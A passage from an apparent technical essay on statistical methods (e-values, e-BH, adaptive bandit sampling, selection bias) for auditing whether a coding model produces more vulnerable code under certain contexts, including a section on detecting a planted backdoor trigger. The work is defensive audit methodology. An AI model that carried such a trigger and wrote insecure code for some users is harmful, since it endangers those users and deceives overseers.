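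The proof also works for any smaller set if every condition in it meets the threshold for the set's own size. An auditor who flags six conditions with accounts just above 400 therefore can't publish only the one about Tibet and still claim a 5% FDR, because a single condition needs an account of 2,400. CrowdStrike's published result for the control system in Tibet falls far short of that. Its account would have been about 33 even under the more favorable assumptions described earlier, with a known baseline and well-chosen bets. With e-BH, an account of 33 counts as a finding only if at least 72 of the other 119 conditions have accounts as high.

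Xu and colleagues prove that e-BH needs the same number of draws, up to a constant factor, as Jamieson and Jain's method in the setting Jamieson and Jain studied. In simulations by Xu and colleagues, e-BH performed as well as that method or better.

### Stopping rules that depend on every condition

An adaptive auditor usually stops for reasons that involve more than one condition. For example, they may stop when six conditions are on the list or when the best account hasn't grown for a week. Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) show in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure* that such rules can invalidate accounts that are valid on their own. The expected value of an e-process for condition B is guaranteed to be at most 1 when the auditor stops, provided that the decision to stop depends only on B's results. If the decision also depends on condition A's results, the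 guarantee fails whenever those results reveal something about B's future draws.

This can happen when an auditor reuses baseline answers. Suppose the auditor keeps one numbered series of baseline answers and uses answer 51 for the 51st pair of every condition. If condition A has already had 200 pairs and condition B only 50, the auditor knows the grades of the next 150 baseline answers for B. A vulnerable baseline answer can only reduce B's account or leave it unchanged, so the auditor can stop sampling B just before the next one. If B is harmless and the bets use λ = 0.23, B's account then grows by an average factor of about 1.23 between the 50th pair and the stopping point, even though each bet would have been fair to someone who saw only B's results.

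Wang and colleagues rule this out by requiring that, once the auditor has chosen the prompts for a round, the new answers are independent of earlier rounds. The choice of prompts can depend on the past in any way. Under this condition, accounts that multiply one valid factor per round remain valid for stopping rules that use all the data, and e-BH controls the FDR whenever the auditor stops.

The assumption allows answers within a round to depend on each other. The auditor can therefore generate one baseline answer to a task, use it for every condition in that round, and never use it again. A round of all 120 conditions then takes 121 draws instead of 240.

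A fixed copy of an open-weight model, with no memory between prompts, meets this requirement. An online service might not. Suppose the provider switches between two versions of the model every few days, and a condition raises the vulnerability rate in one version and lowers it by the same amount in the other. The auditor could then infer from the results for other conditions which version is running, and so when the next difference is likely to be positive.

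### Findings that later draws can remove

Under e-BH, extra draws can make the auditor lose findings. Suppose six accounts stand at 450, 440, 430, 420, 410 and 405, and the rest are below 100. All six are above 400, the threshold for six findings, so the auditor flags them. One more draw for the sixth condition then gives a secure answer, which reduces its account from 405 to 364. This is too low for six findings, and the other five accounts are below the 480 required for five, so the auditor can no longer flag any of the six.

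With one condition, the auditor can keep a flag after the account falls, because Ville's inequality covers the highest balance. Tavyrikov, Goeman and de Heide (2025), in *Carefree multiple testing with e-processes*, argue that a method for many conditions should offer the same protection, so that nobody regrets collecting more data. But they show that running e-BH on the highest balances doesn't always control the FDR. In their counterexample, two harmless accounts usually start at zero but occasionally both start high. At each later step, either both halve or one doubles while the other halves. Each account is fair by itself, but in a million simulated runs the FDR was about 1.08 times the stated level. In the same example, averaging the highest balances also fails to control the family-wise error rate.

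The excess is small here, and there is none when the accounts are independent. One general fix is to shrink each highest balance M with a function called an adjuster, such as √M − 1, which turns it back into a valid e-process, but this requires many more draws. With another of the paper's adjusters, (M − 1 − ln M)/(ln M)², the highest balance must reach about 46,000 to give an adjusted value of 400, which takes 540 draws instead of 301 in the running example. Tavyrikov and colleagues also found an appreciable loss of power in a simulation with 200 hypotheses.

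Lin and colleagues prove that the auditor can avoid the problem by no longer sampling conditions once they are flagged. The accounts of those conditions then stop changing, so together they still meet the threshold, and new findings can only lower the threshold. Jamieson and Jain's sampling rule already works this way. An auditor who wants more draws from a flagged condition, perhaps to measure its uplift, can take them without betting, which also leaves the account unchanged.

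### Merging evidence against the global null

An auditor who only needs to know whether the model reacts to any context can combine the accounts into one test. The Bonferroni test rejects the global null when the largest of the n accounts reaches n/α. An averaging test rejects when the mean of the accounts reaches 1/α. It never rejects later than the Bonferroni test, because a single account of n/α brings the mean to at least 1/α. With 120 accounts and α = 0.05, for example, one account of 2,400 brings the mean to at least 20. The auditor can also multiply the accounts and reject when the product reaches 1/α.

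Whether the average or the product works better depends on how many conditions have an effect. If 120 accounts are all at 1.05, the average is 1.05 but the product is about 350. If one account is at 3,000 and the other 119 are at 0.5, the average is 25.5 and the product is practically zero. Bharti and colleagues propose a balanced test, which puts half the starting money on the average and half on the product. Its weakness is that if one of them contributes nothing, the other has to reach 40, so the test would not yet reject in the example with one large account.

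They also derive upper bounds on the expected stopping time of each test. The table gives the leading terms of these bounds, without constants, for many conditions and a very small α. Time is in rounds, with one observation of every condition per round.

| Test | One condition affected | All conditions affected | Validity under adaptive allocation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bonferroni | ln(1/α) + ln n | ln(1/α) + ln n | Valid |
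| Average | ln(1/α) + ln n | ln(1/α) | Valid |
| Product | ln(1/α) + n ln n | (1/n) ln(1/α) | Valid only if conditions share no draws |
| Balanced | ln(1/α) + ln n | (1/n) ln(1/α) | Valid only if conditions share no draws |

In simulations with 250 streams, the product had still not rejected after 1,000 rounds when only a few streams deviated, but it rejected within about 50 rounds when 75% did. When 30% deviated, all four tests took about the same time. The pattern was similar for a medical imaging model whose predictions were biased on eight of ten image types, such as chest X-rays and mammograms. The product and the balanced test rejected first. After a correction that left the predictions biased on only one type, the Bonferroni test and the average rejected first.

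The last column of the table follows from how the accounts grow. An average of valid accounts has an expected value of at most 1 under any dependence, and the Bonferroni test rejects only if the average does. The product is safe if the auditor samples one condition at a time with fresh draws, because it is then a single account that takes a series of fair bets. It fails when conditions share a baseline answer within a round. If 120 harmless conditions share a baseline answer and every bet is λ = 0.23, a secure baseline answer favors all 120 bets. The expected value of the product after one round is then about 137, although each account has an expected value of 1. The plan with 121 draws per round therefore works with the average but not with the product.

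These tests remain valid under adaptive allocation if the stated assumptions hold, but the stopping times in the table no longer apply because they are for designs that sample every condition in every round. The potential saving is large when few conditions have an effect. If only one of 120 conditions raises the rate from 19% to 27.2%, an auditor who uses an equal split and the Bonferroni test needs about 47,000 draws to reject the global null. An auditor who knew which condition to sample would need 151. In *Multi-Armed Sequential Hypothesis Testing by Betting*, Sandoval, Waudby-Smith and Jordan (2026) study tests in which the auditor chooses one condition at a time and tries to do as well as someone with that knowledge. They derive matching upper and lower bounds for how fast the evidence can grow and how long rejection takes on average.

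### Conditions added midway

Auditors often think of new conditions during an audit. If the first 120 have a threshold of 2,400 each, they already use the full 5%, and every addition raises the total. The easiest solution is to plan for 120 conditions, start with 100 and keep 20 slots empty. An empty slot counts as an account that stays at 1, so the thresholds of 2,400 for one finding and 400 for six don't change when the auditor fills it. Each slot can be used for only one condition, because replacing a condition that looks harmless and restarting the account at 1 can raise the slot's expected value to nearly 2.

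When the number of additions is unknown, the auditor can control the family-wise error rate by reserving part of the error budget for them. They might assign 4% to the original 120 conditions, which raises their thresholds to 3,000, and 1% to later ones. If each later condition gets half of what remains of that 1%, the additions have thresholds of 200, 400, 800 and so on. The first four additions then need less evidence than the original conditions. This is valid because the guarantee only requires the auditor to fix the shares in advance and keep their sum within 5%.

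Xu and Ramdas (2023), in *Online multiple testing with e-values*, do the same for the FDR. Their method, e-LOND, gives the t-th condition a share γₜ of the budget, with all the shares adding up to at most 1. The auditor flags the condition if its e-value reaches

1 / (αγₜ(R + 1)),

where R is the number of conditions flagged before it. Findings therefore make later findings easier. With α = 5% and a share of 0.1, a new condition needs 200 if the list is empty but only about 29 if it already has six entries. The proof is much like the one for e-BH, with the shares in place of 1/n, and it too allows any dependence. In its original form, e-LOND decides on each condition before the next arrives. The argument also covers older accounts that are still open, as long as flagged conditions stay flagged and their accounts stay fixed.

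No share of the budget makes it valid to test a condition on the draws that suggested it. Suppose an auditor has 50 draws for each of 20 client phrases, none of which has any effect, and notices that one phrase has more vulnerable answers than the rest. If the rate is 19% for every phrase, the highest count will typically be about 15. If the auditor opens an account for that phrase and includes those 50 draws, the account starts at about 5 instead of 1. The chance that it ever reaches 20 can then be as high as 26%. As Ramdas and colleagues stress, a bet must be placed before the result that settles it is known, but here the auditor chose the condition after seeing the results.

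The new account should therefore start at 1 and count only draws made after the auditor names the condition. The auditor can still use the earlier draws to choose the size of the bets. If they suggest a rate of 30%, the auditor can design the bets for that rate.

An auditor can use the same draws for several conditions if all of the conditions were defined beforehand. Xu and Ramdas list data reuse as a common source of dependence between tests, and e-LOND and e-BH both allow for this dependence. To make a pooled claim about Tibet, as CrowdStrike may have done, an auditor can open an extra account before the first draw, with the null hypothesis that no configuration mentioning Tibet raises the vulnerability rate. Each draw for one of those configurations then counts toward both the configuration's own account and the pooled account, which takes up one more slot.

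## Rules for choosing which condition to sample next

The false alarm guarantees of e-BH and the Bonferroni threshold hold under any allocation rule, so the auditor can choose a rule purely for speed. Most of these rules come from research on multi-armed bandits, named after a row of slot machines ("one-armed bandits"). In an audit, each condition is a machine, or "arm", and each draw from it is one play.

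A gambler who wants to win as much as possible while playing tries to minimize regret, the shortfall compared with playing the best machine every time. An auditor who treated vulnerable answers as winnings would find the worst condition and keep sampling it. At the 42.1% rate reported for Islamic State, a condition's account would reach 2,400 after about 87 draws, and most of the remaining budget would go to a condition the auditor had already flagged. Xu and colleagues therefore compare the auditor's problem to pure exploration, in which only the final list matters.

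### One affected condition, all of them, or the worst

An auditor who only has to show that a model reacts to some context can stop at the first flag. An auditor who advises clients on which contexts to avoid needs to find most or all of the affected conditions. Jamieson and Jain give bounds for these goals when k of n conditions raise the rate by at least Δ. The table omits constants and very slowly growing terms.

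| Goal | Draws, in units of 1/Δ² | With n = 120, k = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Find most, control the FDR | n | 120 |
| Find most, control the family-wise error rate | (n − k) + k ln(n − k) | 157 |
| Find all, control the FDR | (n − k) ln k + k | 263 |
| Find all, control the family-wise error rate | (n − k) ln k + k ln(n − k) | 300 |

Requiring the audit to find all ten affected conditions more than doubles the number of draws, while the stricter error criterion adds only about 30%. A stricter threshold for flagging requires extra draws only on the 10 affected conditions, but to be confident of finding all ten, the auditor has to sample each of the 110 harmless conditions longer before ruling it out. In the same units, splitting the draws equally across conditions needs at least 298 for any of the four goals and n ln n, or 574, for the last.

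Finding the worst condition is a different problem, called best-arm identification, and its difficulty depends on the gap between the worst condition and the second-worst. If two conditions have rates of 27.2% and 26%, the auditor needs about 4,500 draws of each for a 90% chance that the worse one has the higher observed rate. Few audits need to know which of the two is worse. Until it flags its first condition, Jamieson and Jain's rule for finding most of the affected conditions samples the same conditions as a nearly optimal rule for finding the worst one.

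### Equal rotation

The comparisons below use one example, in which one of 120 conditions has a vulnerability rate of 27.2% and the other 119 have a rate of 19%. The auditor knows the 19% baseline. Every draw uses a task picked afresh at random, and the grader makes the same errors in every condition.

In equal rotation, the auditor samples each condition in turn and repeats the cycle, so 30,000 draws give each condition 250. To keep the family-wise error rate at 5%, the auditor flags a condition at the end if a harmless one would produce at least as many vulnerable answers no more than 1 time in 2,400. That takes at least 70 vulnerable answers, so CrowdStrike's headline count of 68 would fall short. The affected condition reaches 70 about 41% of the time. (The usual normal approximation gives 49%, because it ignores the longer upper tail of the binomial distribution.) Raising the chance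 of flagging the affected condition to 80% takes about 450 draws per condition, or 54,000 in total.

If the auditor also wants to be able to stop at any time, and so uses accounts with a threshold of 2,400, the power after 250 draws from each condition is only about 25%. Either way, 29,750 of the 30,000 draws go to harmless conditions.

### Dropping unpromising conditions

Dropping harmless conditions early therefore provides most of the possible reduction in draws. The auditor can keep an account for each condition, with bets designed for a rate of 27.2%, flag the condition if the account reaches 2,400, and drop it if the account falls to 1/5. The logarithm of a harmless condition's account falls by 0.0183 per draw on average, so the account takes about ln 5 / 0.0183 = 88 draws to reach 1/5.

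The auditor may drop the affected condition if its early samples happen to lower its account. If the condition's rate really is 27.2%, 1 divided by the account is itself a fair betting account. By Ville's inequality, the probability that this reciprocal ever reaches 5, which happens when the original account falls to 1/5, is at most 1/5. The auditor therefore misses the affected condition at most 20% of the time, provided that sampling can continue until every account has reached one of its limits.

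The 119 harmless conditions take about 10,500 draws and the affected one takes about 300. Accounts also overshoot their limits slightly, which brings the average total to about 11,000. A single audit would usually need between 9,000 and 13,000 draws. The table gives the same calculation for other limits, ignoring overshoot.

| Drop when the account falls to | Chance of missing the affected condition | Draws per harmless condition | Average total |
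|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | At most 50% | 38 | 4,700 |
| 1/5 | At most 20% | 88 | 10,800 |
| 1/10 | At most 10% | 126 | 15,300 |
| 1/20 | At most 5% | 164 | 19,900 |
| 1/100 | At most 1% | 252 | 30,400 |

The last row costs about as much as the equal split that misses the affected condition 59% of the time.

These figures depend on the assumptions. If the auditor has to measure the baseline with 5,000 draws and test against a cautious upper limit of 20.3%, the total for the 1/5 rule rises from about 11,000 to about 16,500. The limit on misses applies only to rates of 27.2% or more.

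An older method, distilled sensing, needs no accounts. As Jamieson and Jain describe it, the auditor samples every remaining condition, discards those that score below the baseline, and repeats. Each round removes about half of the harmless conditions. In the running example, four rounds of 50 draws per condition, with each round judged only on its own draws, would use about 11,000 draws and leave about seven harmless conditions. The affected condition would have only a two-thirds chance of surviving all four rounds. The method discards a condition with 9 vulnerable answers out of 50 just as it discards one with 2, although the evidence for discarding it is much weaker.

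Dropping only the conditions already flagged saves very few draws when few conditions are affected. In Jamieson and Jain's simulations, such a rule needed at least about three times as many draws as their own rule.

### How few draws could be enough

*The Sample Complexity of Search over Multiple Populations* (2012) studies how to find one rare "atypical" population among many ordinary ones. It derives a lower bound on the expected number of samples and shows that, under a minor condition, applying Wald's tests to one population after another comes within a constant factor of this bound.

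In the running example, an auditor who tests the conditions one by one with limits of 1/5 and 2,400 and stops at the first flag needs about 6,800 draws on average, compared with 11,000 for testing every condition. However, the chance of a miss is still up to 20%.

The best limit for dropping depends on whether there are other affected conditions to find. Suppose there were endless conditions, with one in 120 affected. Dropping at 1/2 would lose half of the affected conditions, but the auditor would find one after about 9,100 draws on average, compared with about 13,200 when dropping at 1/5. Someone looking for any exploitable trigger could therefore drop conditions early. An auditor with a fixed list needs to be more cautious, because the list may contain only one affected condition.

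Lin and colleagues prove a lower bound for finding all the affected conditions. It covers every method that controls the FDR at all stopping times at level α and misses an affected condition with a probability of at most δ. When α and δ are very small, the number of draws must be at least roughly

(sum over affected conditions of ln(1/α) / growth rate) + (sum over harmless conditions of ln(1/δ) / shrinkage rate),

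where the rates are the average changes per draw in the logarithm of the best account. With α = 5% and δ = 20%, the formula gives 151 + 119 × 88, or about 10,600 draws. These error rates are too large for the approximation to be reliable, however, and the exact bound is only about 3,900. The simple dropping rule is therefore within a factor of three of the best possible.

### Upper confidence bounds

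The dropping rule works well partly because the auditor has guessed the effect size correctly. Jamieson and Jain's rule doesn't need that guess. It always samples the unflagged condition with the highest upper confidence bound. Each draw from a harmless condition shrinks the margin between its observed rate and its upper bound, until the bound drops below those of other conditions. An affected condition's bound can't drop as far, because it probably stays above that condition's higher true rate.

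This estimate of how the allocation rule divides the draws uses the margin from Jamieson and Jain's simulations, scaled to the spread of yes/no outcomes at 19%, and assumes that every observed rate equals the true rate. The affected condition needs 390 draws to reach 2,400, and its upper bound is then about 35.6% (27.2% plus a margin of 8.4 points). A harmless condition reaches the same upper bound after about 96 draws. The total is about 12,000 draws, close to the dropping rule's total, although the allocation rule doesn't use the effect size.

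Observed rates vary by chance, so a few harmless conditions would take more than 96 draws. The width of the margin matters even more, because with the looser margin from Jamieson and Jain's proofs, the rule would behave almost like equal rotation within a budget of 30,000.

### Sampling the condition with the most evidence

A greedy rule always samples the unflagged condition with the largest account. If the bets are likelihood ratios and every condition was equally likely to be affected at the start, that condition is the unflagged one most likely to be affected. Xu and colleagues include this rule among their generic rules.

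A greedy auditor never permanently drops a condition. If the affected condition's account falls to 1/3 early on, the auditor samples other conditions until their accounts fall below 1/3, then returns to it. In the running example, the greedy auditor needs about 6,900 draws on average to flag the affected condition. Testing the conditions one by one takes about as many draws but has a 20% chance of dropping the affected condition. The number of draws the greedy auditor needs varies widely, and about one audit in twenty would need 20,000 or more.

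The greedy order produces the finding sooner, but it saves no draws if the auditor wants to clear the whole list. Bringing 119 harmless accounts down to 1/5 takes the same number of draws in any order.

A greedy rule works less well when the affected conditions differ in strength. Suppose one condition's account is at 100 after 400 draws and another's is at 8 after 40 draws. A greedy auditor samples the first because its account is larger, but at their current growth rates the first needs about 276 more draws to reach 2,400 and the second only about 110. The problem is worse when a condition has a rate of about 22.9%, because its account neither grows nor shrinks on average and a greedy auditor could sample it thousands of times.

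### e-value-based posterior sampling

Lin and colleagues propose a rule, e-PS, that looks at how fast each account grows and adds some randomness. It is modeled on Thompson sampling, a bandit method from 1933. After one draw from every condition, the auditor repeats these steps:

1. For each unflagged condition, divide the logarithm of its account by its number of draws n. This gives its average growth per draw, m.
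2. For each of these conditions, generate a random number from a normal distribution with mean m and variance v/n, where v reflects how much the growth varies from draw to draw.
3. Sample the condition with the highest random number and update its account.
4. Apply e-BH to all the accounts and stop sampling any condition it flags.

Suppose condition A's account stands at 3 after 50 draws, so its average growth is 0.022. Condition B has had five draws, all secure, and its average growth is −0.107. B's random number varies more because B has had fewer draws. If v matches the variance expected at the baseline rate, plus 10%, B's number is higher than A's about one time in 13. B still gets an occasional draw, and its chances improve if the next answers are vulnerable.

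In their simulations, Lin and colleagues set v to 1.1 times the variance observed in each condition so far, which suits the continuous measurements they simulated. With yes/no grades, a condition whose first five answers are all secure has an observed variance of zero, so its random number would be −0.107 every time. Harmless conditions settle at about −0.018, so the auditor would never again sample the condition with five secure answers. An affected condition with a rate of 27.2% starts with five secure answers 20% of the time. Calculating v from the baseline rate avoids the problem.

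Lin and colleagues also prove an upper bound on the draws that e-PS needs to find every affected condition with high probability. For normally distributed data, it matches their lower bound up to logarithmic factors, but these factors are substantial in an audit. With 120 conditions and a 20% chance of a miss, the upper bound for each harmless condition contains ln 120 × ln 600, or about 31, where the lower bound has ln 5, or 1.6. The upper bound shows that the rule scales well with the size of the problem, but it can't be used to set a budget because it also contains an unspecified constant.

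The experiments are better evidence. The simulations used 50 hypotheses, each with a 10% chance of being affected, and effect sizes varied widely. Over 500 trials per setting, e-PS found substantially more affected hypotheses than uniform sampling did for the same number of draws. It also generally outperformed greedy sampling, and its lead grew over time. The FDR stayed under control throughout.

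Lin and colleagues also tested the rule on finding the jokes with a negative average rating in a set of 140, and it beat both alternatives at every budget. Another test was to find watermarked passages, in which a language model had left a hidden statistical signature, among 500 passages read one token at a time. Greedy sampling led at first because it quickly flagged the obvious cases, but e-PS overtook it later. An auditor who expects the budget to run out early might therefore prefer the greedy rule.

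None of these experiments involved 120 yes/no conditions of which only one had an effect. With only one effect, e-PS can't use differences in strength between effects, so I expect it would gain little over the greedy rule.

### Matching an auditor who knows the best condition

For an auditor who only wants to reject the global null, the ideal would be to know from the start which condition provides evidence fastest. Sandoval and colleagues show that no rule in their setting can reject with fewer draws on average than

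ln(1/α) / (growth rate of the best condition with the best bet).

In the running example, this limit is again 151 draws. The SPRUCE method approaches it without being given the best condition or the best bet.

SPRUCE also uses upper confidence bounds, but on the growth of evidence instead of the vulnerability rate. For each condition, the auditor calculates the average growth that the best fixed bet would have earned on the results so far. They add a margin for chance and for having picked the bet in hindsight, and sample the condition with the highest total. Results from all conditions go into one account. In simulations, evidence eventually grew as fast under SPRUCE as it did for someone who sampled only the best condition. Its growth rate stayed close to zero under equal rotation and random choice.

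The proof concerns a fixed number of conditions and an α that shrinks towards zero. With 120 conditions and α = 5%, exploring takes far more than the 151 draws. After 30,000 draws spread evenly, with the exploration settings γ and ζ at about 2 and 1, the main part of the margin is about 1.9, while the growth rate to detect is only 0.02. SPRUCE would therefore still be sampling the conditions in nearly equal rotation.

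The single account also carries a large penalty. In the version that is easier to compute, the auditor subtracts ½ ln(N + 1) + ln 2 from the logarithm of the account for every condition sampled N times. For 120 conditions with 90 draws each, the total is about 350, and harmless conditions offset little of it. The logarithm has to reach only 3.0 for the auditor to reject the global null. In this case, it would be better to keep separate accounts and average them, since the logarithm of the average is at most ln 120, or 4.8, below that of the largest account.

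### A strong backdoor

The calculation is very different if a trigger almost always produces vulnerable code. Suppose a planted backdoor raises the rate of vulnerable answers from a baseline of 5% to 90%. Each vulnerable answer then multiplies the account by 0.90/0.05 = 18, and three in a row bring it to 18³ = 5,832, well past 2,400. The first three answers are all vulnerable 73% of the time.

A secure answer multiplies the account by 0.10/0.95, or about 0.105. With a limit of 1/5, the auditor would drop any condition whose first answer was secure. The search would take about 135 draws but would miss the backdoor about 11% of the time. A limit of 1/20 requires at least two secure answers before the auditor drops a condition, which raises the total to about 270 draws and reduces the chance of a miss to about 1%.

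An equal split also does well here. Six draws per condition, or 720 in total, give about 98% power with the Bonferroni correction. Adaptive sampling cuts the number of draws by more than half, but the 450 it saves are few compared with a single pass through CrowdStrike's 6,050 prompts. If strong backdoors are the only concern, the auditor would do better to put the effort into a longer list of triggers, since no allocation rule can find a trigger that isn't on the list.

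### Parallel draws

Models usually generate many answers at once, so waiting for each grade before choosing the next condition would be slow. Xu and colleagues prove a guarantee for e-BH that also covers sampling several conditions at the same time. The auditor only has to set the bets for a batch before seeing any of its results.

Batches use more draws because the auditor finds out that a condition has reached a limit only at the end of a batch. If the auditor checks the 1/5 limit after every 50 draws of a condition instead of after every draw, the total rises from about 11,000 to about 17,000. The chance of missing the affected condition falls to about 9%, because an account that dips below 1/5 in the middle of a batch can recover before the check. Checking after every draw with a limit of 1/10 gives nearly the same chance of a miss with about 16,000 draws, so batches of 50 need only about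 10% more draws for similar reliability.

Greedy and upper-bound rules need a change for parallel sampling, because without new results between choices they would pick the same condition for every slot in the batch. The auditor can take the top 20 conditions instead of the top one. With e-PS, drawing new random numbers for each slot automatically spreads the batch across conditions.

### Unequal costs

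When some conditions cost more per draw, for example because the prompt includes a whole codebase, a sensible rule is to compare growth per dollar. If one account grows by 0.03 per draw at 10 cents and another by 0.02 at 2 cents, the second provides over three times as much evidence per dollar. When the auditor is looking for a single example and all conditions are equally suspicious, the auditor should sample the cheapest ones first.

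Saving on grading in the same way is risky. If the auditor scans each answer with a static analyser and sends only the suspicious ones to a human, vulnerable code will be more common among the graded answers than in the model's normal output. An account that treats the graded answers as ordinary draws will then grow even for a harmless condition. The auditor can use the analyser's results to decide which condition to sample next, but has to commit to grading each new answer before seeing it.

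### Prior suspicion

An auditor of a Chinese model may have reason to suspect a mention of Tibet more than one of a football club. They can express this by starting the accounts with different amounts, as long as they fix the amounts in advance and the average is at most 1. If five suspicious conditions out of 120 share half of the starting money, their accounts start at 12 each and the other 115 at about 0.52 each.

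With a threshold of 2,400, a suspicious condition's money now has to grow by a factor of 200, which takes about 266 draws instead of 391. Any other condition's money has to grow by a factor of 4,600, which takes about 424 draws. A good guess saves 125 draws on the affected condition, and a bad one adds 33. The error guarantees of both the Bonferroni threshold and e-BH still hold, because the expected total of the harmless accounts is no larger than before.

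Suspicion can also guide when to drop a condition, which saves more draws. Suppose the auditor drops each of the five suspicious conditions when 95% of its starting money is lost, and each of the others when two-thirds is lost. If there is an even chance that the affected condition is one of the five, the overall chance of a miss is at most about 19%. This is about the same as with a uniform limit of 1/5, but the audit takes about 8,000 draws instead of 11,000. If the affected condition is not one of the five, however, the chance of a miss rises to as much as 33%. An auditor who samples mainly what they already suspect will also tend to confirm their suspicions.

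### Early bad luck

Any rule that saves draws on harmless conditions can also sample an affected condition too little. A condition with a rate of 27.2% has about a 20% chance of producing at most one vulnerable answer in its first ten draws. A harmless condition has about a 41% chance of the same result, so the result is only weak evidence that a condition is harmless. A rule that stopped sampling at that point would miss about one in five affected conditions with the 27.2% rate.

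A minimum number of draws per condition protects against the worst cases. Setting aside a small share of the budget for random checks of dropped conditions helps much less. If 1,000 draws are spread over 119 dropped conditions, each gets eight or nine, too few to reveal an uplift of 8 points. Lowering the limit for dropping would work better. The auditor can also return to a dropped condition, but its account has to continue from its previous value. If the affected condition's account stood at 1/5, it would need about 470 further draws on average to reach 2,400.

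### When adaptive allocation gains little

An adaptive rule needs enough early results. Booz Allen had an average of seven or eight scored runs for each combination of model and condition. After eight draws, an affected condition's account in the running example has typically grown by a factor of only about 1.2, and chance often changes it by more than that in either direction, so the auditor can't yet tell which conditions to sample more. Shortening the list of conditions, or using the whole budget on a few suspicious ones, would help more than any allocation rule.

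The gain is also small when most conditions have an effect, because there are few harmless ones to drop. If all 120 conditions raised the rate to 27.2%, each would need several hundred draws, and auditors could save draws only if they stopped sampling each condition as soon as it was flagged.

An equal split is still better when the auditor wants to publish similarly precise rates for every condition. Under the dropping rule, a typical harmless condition gets fewer than 100 draws, so its 95% margin is around 8 points or more, compared with about 5 points after 250 draws.

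## Estimating the size of an effect found by adaptive search

When a condition's account reaches its threshold, the auditor can claim that the condition raises the vulnerability rate, with a known limit on the risk of a false alarm. This guarantee does not measure the size of the effect. The observed rate of a flagged condition is usually too high, because the auditor picked it out of many or stopped sampling when it looked high. Observed rates are biased downward when an allocation rule gives fewer draws to conditions with low early results.

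### The largest of many results

Suppose all 120 conditions have a true rate of 19% and get 250 draws each. The highest count among them will average about 64 vulnerable answers, or 25.6%. An auditor who published only that condition would report an uplift of more than 6 points where none exists. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2023) explains this bias, known as the winner's curse. People are more likely to select an option when they overestimate it, so the bias appears even if every estimate is unbiased on its own.

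A strict threshold exaggerates real effects in the same way. Under equal rotation, where a flag requires at least 70 vulnerable answers out of 250, a condition with a true rate of 27.2% has an average observed rate of about 30% in the audits that flag it. Audits flag a condition with a true rate of 23% only about 4% of the time, but its observed rate in those audits averages about 29%, so an uplift of 4 points looks like one of 10.

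None of this shows that CrowdStrike's 27.2% is due to chance. If all 120 true rates were exactly 19%, at least one condition would reach 68 vulnerable answers in about 11% of audits. That figure depends on the baseline. If every true rate, including the baseline, were 21%, the highest count would average about 70, and a baseline sample of 250 would still show 19% or less about a quarter of the time. On the other hand, the Tibet condition was probably not the highest of the 120, since the rate reported for Islamic State was 42.1%. CrowdStrike also describes political biases as somewhat easy to anticipate, which makes an effect of Tibet more plausible than an effect of a retail company.

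The rates for all 121 configurations would help settle the question. If every configuration had the same true rate, the observed rates would still vary by chance, with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. If ten of the configurations mention Tibet, their 2,500 draws would give the average rate for Tibet to within about 1.7 points. Fresh draws would be even better, because 850 of them for the published condition would easily distinguish a true rate of 19% from one of 27.2%.

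### Stopping on a high result

The extreme case is an auditor who samples a condition until the first vulnerable answer. If that takes N draws, the observed rate is 1/N. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, give its average as

μ ln(1/μ) / (1 − μ),

where μ is the true rate. For a true rate of 19%, the average observed rate is 39%. A run of early vulnerable answers ends the sampling before later draws can dilute it.

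The bias is smaller with betting accounts. If a condition's true rate is 27.2% and the bets are designed for that rate, the observed rate averages about 30% when the account reaches 20. With a threshold of 2,400, the average falls to about 28.4% because the auditor has taken more draws by then.

An auditor can also introduce bias by looking back through the results and quoting the rate at its peak. *On the bias, risk and consistency of sample means in multi-armed bandits* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2019) calls this rewinding. An auditor can base a flag on an account's highest balance, but the highest observed rate is not a fair estimate.

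### Sampling less after a low start

Suppose the auditor takes 50 draws of a harmless condition and adds 200 more only if at least 10 of the first 50 are vulnerable. If the true rate is 19%, the auditor stops after 50 draws about half the time, and the observed rate in those audits averages 14.7%. When sampling continues, the final rate averages 19.9%. The average over all audits is 17.2%, almost 2 percentage points too low, because the extra draws pull high early rates back towards 19% while low early rates are recorded without further sampling.

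Nie, Tian and colleagues (2017) prove in *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* that an option's sample average is biased downward, or at best unbiased, if the option and the total number of draws are fixed in advance and the allocation rule meets two conditions. The first, "exploit", means that if the rule samples an option, it would also sample it if that option's average were higher, all else being equal. The second, "independence of irrelevant options", means that when the rule passes over an option, that option's results don't affect which other one it samples. Greedy rules and common upper-confidence-bound rules satisfy both conditions.

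An auditor who stops sampling each condition once it is flagged violates the Exploit condition, because a higher rate can then lead to fewer draws. The theorem therefore doesn't cover most of the audits described here.

### When the bias is positive or negative

Shin and colleagues call the title of the paper by Nie and colleagues misleading for practitioners, who often stop early and study the best-looking option. For a condition chosen in advance, they derive the formula

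bias = −Cov(observed rate, number of draws) / (expected number of draws).

The bias has the opposite sign to the covariance. It is negative if high observed rates tend to go with many draws, and positive if high rates lead to early stopping. The table gives the sign when the results influence only one decision.

| Effect of a higher result for a condition | Sign of the bias |
|---|---|
| The auditor samples it more | Negative |
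| The auditor stops sooner | Positive |
| The auditor is more likely to report it | Positive |

When the results influence several decisions, the bias can be upward or downward. lil'UCB, a method for finding the best option, samples by upper confidence bounds, stops when one option has far more draws than the others, and reports that option. Shin and colleagues show that the reported option's average is always biased upwards, but they leave open whether this is true of other methods for finding the best option.

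The sign of the bias also depends on the outcome. Shin, Rinaldo and Ramdas (2020), in *On Conditional Versus Marginal Bias in Multi-Armed Bandits*, analyze sequential halving, which drops the lower half of the options after each round. They find that an option's average is too low over all runs but too high in the runs it wins. For tests that can stop at an upper or a lower boundary, they find that the results exaggerate the difference in "the direction of decision". Flagged conditions therefore tend to look worse than they are, and dropped conditions tend to look better than they are.

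### Confidence sequences corrected for selection

A confidence sequence for one condition remains valid under any allocation rule and any stopping rule, so it accounts for two of these biases, but not for the choice of which intervals to report. *Post-selection inference for e-value based confidence intervals* (Xu, Wang and Ramdas, 2022) gives the example of a scientist who tests many vaccines and reports only the intervals that lie entirely above zero, all of which are wrong if no vaccine works.

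Their remedy, e-BY, controls the false coverage rate, which is the expected share of reported intervals that miss the true value. To keep it at 5%, an auditor who reports k of 120 conditions gives each an interval at the level

1 − 0.05 × k/120.

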